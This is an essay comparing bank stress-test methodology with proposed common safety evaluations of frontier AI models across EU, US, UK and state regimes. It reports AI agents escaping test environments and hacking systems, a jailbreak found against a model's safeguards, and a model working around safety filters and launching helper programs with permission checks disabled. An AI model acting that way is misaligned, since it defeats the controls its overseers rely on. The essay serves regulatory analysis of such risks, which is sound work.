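A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model or take it off the market.

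This resembles the 2009 bank stress test, which also began with the firms' own estimates. But supervisors examined those banks together and gave them common ranges of loss rates. The AI Office can evaluate one model because of a particular concern without evaluating its competitors, and it is not required to give the next model the same test.

The Commission may soon use its new powers. On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

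The Act could limit an investigation because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the Act therefore did not cover the escaped agents. If they are right, the EU's binding powers apply only after the stage at which the voluntary American review takes place.

### State laws that let developers write the rules

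California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations would therefore face the EU's stricter rules but not California's.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe and what it will do about them. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

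SB 53 binds each developer to its own published rules, but it does not set the threshold for adding safeguards or choose the test. One developer could add safeguards when its model can break into a small company's network without help, another could wait until its model can break into a well-defended bank, and both could comply. The law is useful for catching broken promises, but not for judging how well developers measure their own risks.

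New York and Illinois have similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027 and places a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office will have experienced bank supervisors nearby, but the law does not give it a standard test to run.

These laws may not last in their present form. A bipartisan draft in Congress, released the same week as Trump's order, would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

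### Proposals for mandatory tests

Congress has so far left federal testing voluntary. One bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluations of certain models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 includes security testing of frontier models.

An unsigned proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), comes closer to bank supervision. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a common scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would place models on this scale and set the safeguards required at each level. The proposal takes this idea from nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

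Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, an arrangement based partly on the oversight of major financial institutions. They would have full access to models and buildings, and would test whether each developer's safeguards matched the hazard level of its model. More dangerous capabilities would therefore bring stricter requirements, a link that the American order lacks. This would be a single test only if examiners at different companies used the same methods.

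Some developers want binding rules too. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in November 2026 that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators based inside AI companies. He also wanted a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one, and suggested that the government have the power to block training or releases.

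On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits under which developers would prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next capability threshold. The leading developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, agreeing to police themselves. Amodei wanted to go further, arguing that only a law could ensure that every developer complied.

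David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Large developers can spread the fixed cost of audits and evaluations over a huge business, while a company that makes many small custom models cannot. Congress could partly address this objection by testing only the most capable models, just as it exempts smaller banks from the Fed's stress test. But VandeHei and Allen note that some small models are also dangerous, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards.

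Australia has also proposed mandatory evaluations. Its government has been considering tougher rules since an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for Medicare data in June 2026 (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November). The EU's experience shows that a legal duty to evaluate does not by itself produce a common evaluation, because each developer may be able to satisfy it with a different test.

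### How far each regime is from a common evaluation

The table sets the main regimes beside the Fed's stress test.

| Regime | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Same test for every developer or bank? | Binding? | What follows from the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed stress test | The Fed | The Fed | Yes, with some firm-specific terms | Yes | A capital requirement |
| US hacking benchmark | The NSA and other agencies | The government | One threshold, but only for developers that take part | Not under the order | Early access for the government and trusted partners |
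| US and UK testing institutes | The institutes | The institutes | Possible for the models they receive | No | Advice to the developer |
| EU AI Act | Developers, or the AI Office for its own evaluations | Developers, or the AI Office and its experts | No | Yes | Possible fines and limits on sale |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | Developers, sometimes with outside testers | No | Yes, as to the developer's own framework | Penalties for breaking that framework |
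| Unsigned US proposal | Federal agencies | Federal examiners | Common hazard levels | It would be | Safeguards set for each level |

The American benchmark is the existing regime closest in design to a common evaluation, because one body measures models against one threshold. Congress would still have to require every frontier developer to take part, and the NSA would have to give each model comparable tools and computing power. The benchmark would then be a common evaluation of hacking ability only, and other dangers would need separate tests.

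The EU already has the legal power to examine a model and act on the result. It mainly lacks a fixed set of tasks and a schedule for applying them to all the developers it covers. The British institute has tested models from competing developers but would need a right of access to them. SB 53 is the furthest from a common evaluation, because California would have to replace the thresholds and tests that developers now choose for themselves.

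## What one model fitted to unlike banks gets right and wrong

Large banks must all take the same test, but the principle of equal treatment does not determine which model the test should use. A model that projected a 5% loss on every loan would treat all banks equally, and so would one with hundreds of variables. Glasserman and Li, of Columbia Business School, asked how a regulator should choose a single model when banks differ. They found that the most obvious method, combining all the banks' data and ignoring which bank each figure came from, can penalize a bank for a feature of its loans that causes no losses. Their correction removes this distortion but makes the forecasts less accurate on average.

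### A line for each bank and one line for all

Suppose that a bank's loan losses depend on one feature, its past-due rate, which is the percentage of its loans on which borrowers are late with payments. Glasserman and Li describe each bank with its own straight line:

Y = a + bX + error

Y is the bank's loss rate and X is its past-due rate. The slope, b, is how many percentage points the loss rate rises when the past-due rate rises by one point. The intercept, a, is the part of the loss rate that does not depend on late payments. It can differ between two banks with the same past-due rate because one is better at collecting debts or has better computer systems. The error is chance variation. In the full analysis, X stands for many features, including scenario variables such as unemployment, but one feature is enough to show the problem.

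The regulator has to replace all these lines with one. The natural choice is a pooled model, a single line fitted to the combined data of all the banks. The regulator picks the a and b that give the smallest average squared error, where the error is the gap between the forecast and the actual loss rate. Squaring makes large errors count for more and stops overestimates from canceling underestimates.

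Pooling gives the single line with the smallest average squared error across the same banks. If the banks share one line, pooling estimates it from far more data than any one bank could supply, which helps because severe recessions are rare. The forecast also satisfies equal treatment, because it depends only on the portfolio.

### How pooling can find a link that does not exist

Consider two invented banks that count equally in the regulator's data.

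| | Low-loss bank | High-loss bank |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rate | 1% | 3% |
| Average past-due rate | 2% | 6% |
| Variance of the past-due rate within the bank | 1 | 1 |
| True slope | 0 | 0 |

A variance of 1 means each bank's past-due rate typically moves about one percentage point above or below its own average. The true slope is zero because these movements don't affect losses. The low-loss bank, for example, loses 1% whether 1% or 3% of its loans are past due.

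The pooled slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Across both banks, the average past-due rate is 4% and the average loss rate is 2%. The low-loss bank is 2 points below average on late payments and 1 point below on losses, while the high-loss bank is above average by the same amounts. This gives:

Covariance = ½ × (−2) × (−1) + ½ × 2 × 1 = 2

Variance of X = 1 within the banks + [½ × (−2)² + ½ × 2²] between them = 5

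Pooled slope = 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4

The line has to pass through the two averages, so its intercept is 2 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.4, and the regulator's forecast is 0.4 + 0.4X. The model therefore predicts 0.4 points of extra losses for every extra point of late payments, although late payments don't predict losses at either bank. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when combining groups creates or reverses a trend in this way.

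If the low-loss bank's past-due rate rises from 2% to 4%, its projected loss rate rises from 1.2% to 2.0%, while its actual loss rate stays at 1%. On $100 billion of loans, the increase adds $800 million of projected losses that will not happen. The bank could also cut its projected losses by reducing late payments, but its actual losses would not fall.

The false slope appears because the past-due rate helps identify the bank. A rate of 2% usually belongs to the low-loss bank and a rate of 6% to the high-loss bank, so the regression uses late payments as a partial substitute for the bank names that the regulator left out of the data. Glasserman and Li call this the misdirection of legitimate information. Late payments are a legitimate input, but here they affect the forecast by indicating which bank it is for.

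This can hurt a bank that had nothing to do with the original pattern. Glasserman and Li imagine a bank that suffers large losses in downturns because its outdated computer systems leave it monitoring borrowers badly. The bank also happens to lend heavily to energy companies. A model fitted to this history without data on computer systems would probably overstate the risk of energy loans and project higher losses for every other energy lender. This would still be equal treatment in the Fed's sense, since any two banks with the same energy loans would get the same inaccurate loss projection for them.

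Pooling can reverse the direction of a real effect. Suppose each extra percentage point in the past-due rate raises losses by 0.3 points at both banks. The bank with an average past-due rate of 2% is poor at collecting debts and has an intercept of 3%, so it loses 3.6% on average. The bank with an average rate of 6% is good at collecting them and has an intercept of 1%, so it loses 2.8%. The pooled slope is then −0.1. The regulator's model would forecast lower losses when more borrowers fell behind, although losses at each bank would rise.

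One bank's improvement can also worsen another's result. Suppose the low-loss bank in the original example reduces its loss rate from 1% to 0.8%. This widens the gap between the two banks, and the pooled slope rises from 0.40 to 0.44. The loss forecast for a bank with 10% of its loans past due, as might happen in a recession, would then rise from 4.4% to 4.54%. Glasserman and Li find that this can happen with realistic numbers. By their estimates for credit cards, an improvement at JPMorgan Chase would raise Citigroup's expected loss forecast in a pooled model.

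### Estimating the differences and then discarding them

In their remedy, the regulator first fits a model with a common slope and a separate constant for each bank, known as a fixed effect. The constants absorb lasting differences between banks, so the slope reflects only how a bank's losses change when its own past-due rate changes. The regulator then discards the constants and forecasts every bank's losses with the same intercept and slope.

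In the two-bank example, the first step gives an overall average of 2%, a constant of −1 for the low-loss bank, a constant of +1 for the high-loss bank and a slope of zero, which removes the false penalty for late payments. Discarding the constants leaves a forecast of 2% for both banks, whatever their past-due rates.

The constants have to be centered (average zero across the banks) so that the average forecast still equals the average loss after the regulator discards them. If the regulator instead described the high-loss bank as 2 points worse than the low-loss bank and then discarded that difference, the model would forecast a 1% loss for both, half their average loss of 2%.

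With a single feature, the corrected slope is a weighted average of the banks' own slopes:

Corrected slope = Σ(pσ²b) ÷ Σ(pσ²)

Here p is a bank's weight in the data, σ² is the variance of its past-due rate and b is its true slope. A bank whose past-due rate varies more gets more influence because it provides more evidence about the effect of late payments. In the example, each bank's slope has a weight of one half. The pooled method weights the same two slopes at −0.3 and 1.3, then adds the false link created by the difference in intercepts. Because the low-loss bank's weight is negative, the pooled slope would rise if that bank became better at limiting the damage from late payments and its own slope fell.

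Glasserman and Li borrow the method from research on fairness in statistical models, where it is called formal equality of opportunity. It resembles a job competition in which applicants' merits affect how they do, but their identity has no separate influence. For a bank, the merits are the features of its portfolio.

### The price in accuracy

The correction makes the forecasts in the example much less accurate. The table compares the correction with pooling and with a separate model for each bank, assuming no chance variation in losses.

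| Model | Forecast for low-loss bank at its average past-due rate | Forecast for high-loss bank at its average past-due rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each bank | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0 |
| Pooled model | 1.2% | 2.8% | 0.2 |
| Corrected common model | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |

The mean squared error rises from 0.2 to 1, so a typical error grows from about 0.45 to 1 percentage point. The separate models are perfect, but they break the rule of equal treatment.

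The corrected model's larger errors are also a safety problem. If each bank has $100 billion of loans, the model overstates the low-loss bank's losses by $1 billion and understates the high-loss bank's losses by the same amount. The capital requirement would then be too low for the bank that most needs capital. The pooled model's estimate for this bank is more accurate because it partly reflects which bank is being tested.

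Glasserman and Li prove that this conflict is unavoidable within their framework. Any other common line with smaller errors than the corrected one must gain that accuracy by using portfolio features to infer a bank's identity. A regulator who objects to this has to accept the larger errors.

How much a regulator should object to a false slope depends on what the model is for. If the aim were only to forecast next year's losses at the same banks, a clue to a bank's identity would be useful. But the Fed's model also sets requirements, and banks respond to them. The case for the correction is stronger when banks can alter the feature in question, because a false slope lets them lower their requirements through changes that do not affect losses. It is also stronger when new banks take the test or existing ones change their business, because the slope may then no longer predict losses.

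The correction also gives the regulator information it should not discard. A large positive constant shows that a bank loses more than its portfolio would suggest. Glasserman and Li would leave causes such as poor internal governance to examiners. But examiners' findings do not feed into the stress capital buffer, so the bank might hold too little capital until good supervision fixes the weakness.

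### Why equal outcomes would go too far

A different idea of fairness, called demographic parity, would require the model to produce the same range of results for every bank. In hiring, for example, it would mean that an applicant's chance of a job offer did not depend on race or gender.

A regulator could do this by judging each bank against its own history. It would use a separate model to forecast a bank's losses and see where the forecast fell in that bank's usual range. If the forecast was at the 80th percentile, the regulator would average the 80th-percentile forecasts of all the banks and assign that figure to the bank.

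Suppose each of two banks always has losses equal to half its past-due rate. One bank averages 2% past due and loses 1%, and the other averages 6% and loses 3%. This time the riskier portfolio fully explains the higher losses. Both the pooled and the corrected model would estimate the right slope of 0.5 and forecast each bank's losses exactly. Demographic parity would give both banks a forecast of 2% in an average year.

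Suppose both banks have a past-due rate of 4%. The safer bank gets a loss forecast of 3% because this is a bad year for it, while the riskier bank gets 1% because this is a good year for it. Both in fact lose 2%. Two banks with the same portfolio would therefore receive different results, which the Fed's principle forbids. Glasserman and Li reject the method because it ignores differences in risk that banks have chosen and that a capital requirement ought to reflect.

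They allow that a milder adjustment of this kind could make sense when a firm is not responsible for its average. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, the Fed supported emergency lending to small businesses, and regulators excluded the loans in its program from banks' capital requirements so that banks would not be penalized for taking part. This reasoning does not apply to a bank that prefers risky borrowers.

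### What public data show about real banks

To see whether the problem matters outside invented examples, Glasserman and Li collected public filings by the 35 largest banking companies from 2001 to 2021. They examined credit cards, first-lien mortgages (those with the first claim on a home), commercial real estate loans and business loans. For each type, they included only banks with at least 18 years of data. They combined the earlier records of banks that later merged.

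They related each bank's loss rate to its past-due rate four quarters earlier. Some versions also used an index of seven economic variables, including unemployment, growth and house prices. Because there were too few recession quarters to study alone, they gave the worst quarter twice the weight of the best one. They also gave more weight to larger loan portfolios.

Glasserman and Li tested whether the banks shared the same intercept, the same slope for late payments and the same response to the economy, and they could reject all three hypotheses for all four loan types. On credit cards, JPMorgan Chase's intercept was three percentage points higher than Wells Fargo's. Glasserman and Li also found large differences between banks when they used a model that allowed curved relationships.

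These differences varied by type of loan. Citizens had the highest constant of any bank for first-lien mortgages but one of the lowest for credit cards. A single adjustment for each bank's general quality would therefore be wrong for some of its loans.

The next step was to estimate how far these differences distorted a pooled slope. The table shows the results for the version without the economic index. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods really had the same slope.

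| Loan type | Average loss rate, % | Pooled slope | Corrected slope | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 2.50 | 0.782 | 0.833 | 0.009 |
| First-lien mortgages | 0.22 | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Commercial real estate | 0.19 | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.464 |
| Business loans | 0.41 | 0.208 | 0.219 | 0.040 |

The gap is statistically significant for every loan type except commercial real estate. It is largest in relative terms for mortgages, where the pooled slope is 24% too low by the corrected standard. For credit cards and business loans, it is about 5% or 6%.

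The commercial real estate result shows that differences between banks do not always distort a common model, since those banks also had different intercepts. Pooling creates a false slope only when banks with unusually high or low losses also tend to have unusually high or low past-due rates. If the two are unrelated, the differences make individual forecasts less accurate but do not bias the slope.

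For mortgages, Glasserman and Li multiply the gap of 0.015 by the average bank's past-due rate of 4.01% to get 0.06 percentage points. This is about 27% of the average loss rate, which they equate with 27% more capital against such losses. That calculation exaggerates the effect on a typical bank, because the pooled and corrected models give the same forecast at the average past-due rate. Their forecasts would differ by 0.06 points for a bank whose past-due rate is about four points above or below that average. The corrected model would project higher losses for banks with many late mortgages and lower losses for banks with few.

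The effect on total capital might also be modest, because home mortgages accounted for less than 4% of the loan losses the Fed projected in 2026. But a large relative error in the mortgage model could still matter to a bank that mostly finances homes.

### The limits of the evidence

Glasserman and Li do not claim to reproduce the Fed's forecasts. The public filings give a bank's total late payments for each type of loan, while the Fed can see the details of individual loans. Some apparent differences between banks in the public data could be differences between their borrowers, which a more detailed model would pick up.

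The researchers found less evidence that pooling distorted the mortgage slope for late payments when they added a second measure of risk, the reserves that each bank had set aside for expected losses. In this check, which repeated the analysis with data up to 2019, the gap in that slope shrank somewhat and was no longer statistically significant. With the economic index included as well, the probability of a gap at least this large by chance was about 15%. The banks still differed significantly from one another, and the gap for business loans remained significant.

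The paper also could not explain why the banks differed. Management and computer systems may matter, but both are hard to measure. The correction also doesn't account for every difference the paper found. It removes the influence of banks' different average losses but still gives every bank the same slope, so it will misjudge a bank whose losses react unusually strongly to late payments or unemployment.

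Glasserman and Li cite work by Covas, Rump and Zakrajsek, by Kapinos and Mitnik, and by Kupiec that also found strong evidence that banks respond differently to economic shocks. Kapinos and Mitnik argued that a regulator that ignores these differences could substantially underestimate how much capital banks need. A common model can make some banks look too safe, though banks usually complain that it makes them look too risky.

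Guerrieri and Harkrader attributed a sizable share of the variation in banks' performance to factors specific to each bank. They measured this share as what remained after removing the effects of the economy and of the banking industry as a whole. It therefore includes chance events as well as lasting differences in how banks operate, so a regulator could not build all of it into a forecast.

### Adding detail to the common model

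The trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment comes partly from missing data, which is why the Fed could add details such as credit card partnerships to its common models and still treat banks equally. In the two-bank example, suppose the high-loss bank loses more because it rarely asks for collateral. A common model that used data on collateral could then forecast both banks' losses correctly.

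Banks have asked for changes of this kind. In February 2026, six trade groups including SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, told the Fed that several of its models lumped together loans and other exposures with different risks. They wanted finer categories for product types, collateral, industries and credit ratings, and corporate and commercial property models that recognize third-party guarantees. The groups accepted that this would make the models slightly more complex but argued it would promote consistent treatment. Many of their suggestions would use data banks already report.

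This is a good argument for features that many banks share and that the Fed can verify. It becomes weaker as the categories get smaller, because each category contains fewer past defaults from which to estimate a loss rate, and a category with only one bank amounts to a separate model for that bank. The Fed has been reluctant to add such narrow features, including in its replies to banks' appeals. Banks also have a reason to suggest details that would lower their projected losses and omit those that would raise them.

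The correction proposed by Glasserman and Li would not settle these disputes, because it does not determine which features belong in the model. One advantage is that leaving out a feature does not change the corrected slopes, as long as that feature does not move together with the included ones within a bank. A pooled slope can change even if the missing feature only differs between banks.

### Revenue and the limits of a common model

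Most of the firm-specific terms in the Fed's revenue models are constants like those in the correction, but the Fed keeps them when it forecasts. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Model Documentation Pre-Provision Net Revenue (PPNR) Model* (2025) describes the 2025 test's models, which divided revenue and expenses into 23 components. The Fed used separate equations for large and small firms for some components, including trading revenue, investment banking fees and pay. The large-firm equation for investment banking fees used market volatility and bond spreads, while the small-firm equation used only bond spreads.

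Glasserman and Li fitted a simple forecast of trading revenue with and without a separate constant for each bank. With the constants, about 47% of a change in one quarter's revenue, measured relative to trading assets, carried over to the next. In the pooled model, which had no such constants, the figure was 59%. A bank that always earns more than its competitors will probably have high revenue in both quarters, and the pooled model counts this lasting difference as carryover. It would therefore overstate how much of the gain from an unusually good quarter will continue.

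Keeping the constants solves this problem, but the forecast for a firm that moved from trading into managing customers' investments would still reflect an average from its old business. The Fed said its regressions had generally forecast well but acknowledged that they were limited in how well they captured the business practices that produce revenue. The difficulty is greatest for noninterest income, which includes trading revenue, fees for advising on mergers, fees for managing assets and charges on deposit accounts. A custody bank and an investment bank may both depend on such income, but a fall in share prices or a halt in mergers would affect them differently.

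In October 2025 the Fed proposed to base its forecasts of noninterest income and expenses on the banks' own projections. Fed governor Michael Barr objected that this would create bad incentives (Federal Reserve, 2025). The proposal's changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected its new revenue models to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

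On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized its wider stress test reforms and asked for comments on a model of noninterest income intended to reflect more accurately how banks with different business models earn their revenue. The public had 60 days to respond after the notice appeared in the Federal Register, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

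The Fed could pursue this aim and still treat banks equally by modeling each kind of fee separately and applying the same equation to every bank that earns that fee. If the Fed instead relied on banks' own projections, two banks with identical businesses could get different results because one was more optimistic.

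## How frontier developers differ and what a shared test does with the differences

The Fed treats two banks' portfolios as the same when the banks file the same data on the same form. An AI evaluator would first have to decide what counts as a developer's portfolio. It might be the model's weights alone, or the product that customers use, including its filters and its rules about who may open an account. It might also include what the developer's own staff do with the model before release.

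In the notation of the Fed's loan models, a common evaluation has the form

result*ᵢ* = *f*(features*ᵢ*; tasks, scoring)

Here *i* stands for a developer. The features can differ between developers, but the tasks and scoring are the same for everyone. "Same portfolio, same result" means that developers with equal features get equal results, but it does not determine which features belong in the formula. Tools could go on either side of the semicolon, because the evaluator could give every model the same tools or let each developer bring its own.

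### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

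A capability evaluation would give Fable and Mythos the same score. Results for an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, suggest how much the two products can differ in use. Anthropic described a test on the Firefox web browser in its June 2026 system card, a developer's published account of how it tested a model. In each of 250 trials, the model started from a known crash and had to write a working exploit, code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 trials, or 88.4%.

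When Fable 5's filters flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 8.8% of the Firefox trials. The filters fired consistently during Anthropic's hacking tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5 would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 and reported no separate results for Fable 5. That conclusion depends on the filters catching an attack early enough. In another hacking test, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, but on average only after 27 turns. An attacker might learn something useful from those turns.

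Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked the filters before the launch. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete one. AISI warned against comparing these interim results with its tests of other models' safeguards, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. An evaluator that wanted to compare developers' safeguards would first have to set the same methods and testing time for all of them.

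On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to the same two products, and the company disabled both for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. It had seen a demonstration of the technique finding a few minor, already known flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

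Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that by July 1 Anthropic had restored access with a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. A test of the whole product could have detected the improvement, but the evaluator would have to repeat it whenever a developer changed its safeguards.

Developers can currently choose which version to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions explains that the company chose between Fable and Mythos depending on context, and it labels each result with the version tested. For hacking, the company tested Mythos without safeguards, which was the less flattering choice. A common evaluation would need to specify the version in advance, because another developer might choose the one that made it look safer.

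### Opposite rankings from the same tasks

Suppose a hosted model, which runs only on its developer's servers, completes 60% of a set of hazardous tasks without safeguards. Its safeguards stop 90% of those successes:

0.60 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.06

An attacker who uses the product therefore completes 6% of the tasks. Suppose a second developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, so users can remove its safeguards. The table also includes a weaker downloadable model. All the figures are invented.

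| | Hosted model | Downloadable model | Weaker downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without safeguards | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Successes that safeguards stop | 90% | None, if the user removes them | None, if the user removes them |
| Tasks an attacker can complete | 6% | Up to 60% | Up to 40% |

A capability evaluation ranks the hosted model as more dangerous than the weaker downloadable model, with success rates of 60% and 40%. A test of what attackers can do with each product reverses the ranking, because safeguards reduce the hosted model's rate to 6% while the downloadable model's stays at 40%. Even much weaker safeguards would reverse the ranking, as long as they stopped more than a third of the hosted model's successes, bringing its rate below 40%.

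The 6% can still understate the risk. If every attempt at a task has an independent 6% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 1 − 0.94¹⁰ = 46% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer can limit these retries by closing suspicious accounts. But a jailbreak that worked on every task, or theft of the weights, would raise the 6% back to 60%.

The 60% score is relevant to how carefully the developer must guard the weights, because a thief would get the model without its filters. The 6% score is more relevant to whether the public should have the product. Using the capability score for both decisions would penalize the hosted developer for abilities that most customers cannot reach. Any user can delete the other developer's safeguards, but using the score of the product as released would still give that developer credit for them.

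### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

Filters offer little protection once a model's weights are public, so the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself worse at hacking by removing cyberattack material from its training data. It published the weights in November 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's hacking ability had grown as a by-product of broader training. Moonshot cut security material from two stages of that training but kept general coding tasks.

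Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, which used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run the attacker's code. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but the released version was still far more capable than its predecessor, Kimi K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

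A test that treats all developers equally can account for this difference without a special rule. If the evaluator tests the published weights, the score will fall by however much the missing training material reduces the model's capability. Unlike a filter, this reduction remains after someone downloads the model. However, a determined user could train some of the missing knowledge back in, so the evaluator would have to try this too before giving the developer full credit.

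Moonshot defended the release partly by comparing Kimi with closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. It did not want a downloadable model to be the most capable at hacking, and said Kimi was still less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier notes that outsiders could not check this comparison, which used Moonshot's internal test. Even if the comparison is accurate, a somewhat weaker model without safeguards could still give most attackers something new if the closed models' safeguards prevent them from using those models' full ability.

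A mistake about a downloadable model is also harder to correct. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but Moonshot cannot recall copies of Kimi. AISI has called the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Attackers can keep improving the tools they use with the same weights. These are good reasons to require a wider safety margin for downloadable models, provided it applies to every developer that publishes weights.

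### What governments have compared

The U.S. Commerce Department's testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has already given models from different developers the same benchmarks. In a comparison that included an earlier Kimi model, scores ranged from 85.5% to 90.2% on a broad test of knowledge and from 16.7% to 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Models that look almost equal in general ability can therefore differ greatly in a dangerous ability, much as Citizens can have high losses on mortgages and low losses on credit cards.

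In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with American closed models on two tests. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page programs. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

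| Measure | Strongest closed models | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws turned into full control of the program | 20 of 41 on average | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones in 10 attempts | 6 and 7, for the best two | 1 |

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. This was a fair way to compare the models' abilities, but it did not measure how much hacking ability each developer had made available to the public, because the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on.

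Anthropic's figures suggest that safeguards could greatly change that comparison. On ExploitBench, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 reached 78% of the available milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 40%. UK AISI and CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32%. If the scores are comparable and Fable 5's filters hold, a Fable user would have only slightly more hacking ability than a Kimi K3 user, even though the underlying models differ widely in ability. The safeguards would narrow the gap but not reverse the ranking, which they did in the invented example.

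The joint test also suited Kimi less well than the other models. Because of Moonshot's hosting arrangements, the institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi, so they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. For the other models, they used more tasks covering more kinds of hacking. Kimi's estimate was therefore less certain because of the evaluators' limited access to the model, not because of its abilities.

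### Selected customers and the developer's own staff

Much of the protection around Mythos comes from careful selection of customers. If a developer gives a model with few filters to 50 hospitals and power companies, an evaluator who attacks the filters won't learn much about the risk. The evaluator would need to examine how the developer checks applicants, secures their accounts and watches for misuse. This is closer to a bank examination than to a numerical stress test.

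A developer may also use a model internally for some time before the public can. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and limited it to a defensive program with a few partners. It released a public model of the same class less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An evaluation timed to the public release would have come after months of use.

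Internal use creates its own risks. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters, and very rare ones in which it started helper programs with permission checks disabled. These cases appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks rather than pursue a goal of its own.

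A developer can also use a model to build the next one. The research group METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Suppose two developers finish identical models on the same day. The first releases its model immediately, while the second keeps its model for six months to speed up research on a successor. Public misuse is a more immediate concern for the first, but the second may have a much stronger model by the time anyone outside tests the original. A common evaluation should therefore start before heavy internal use, whereas the voluntary American review only has to start before trusted partners get access.

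Evaluators also need access to the models. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time it had done so (Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI had tested Mythos 5 on its simulated networks only months earlier. Such gaps make it harder to compare models over time, even when the tasks stay the same.

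### How much the test setup changes a score

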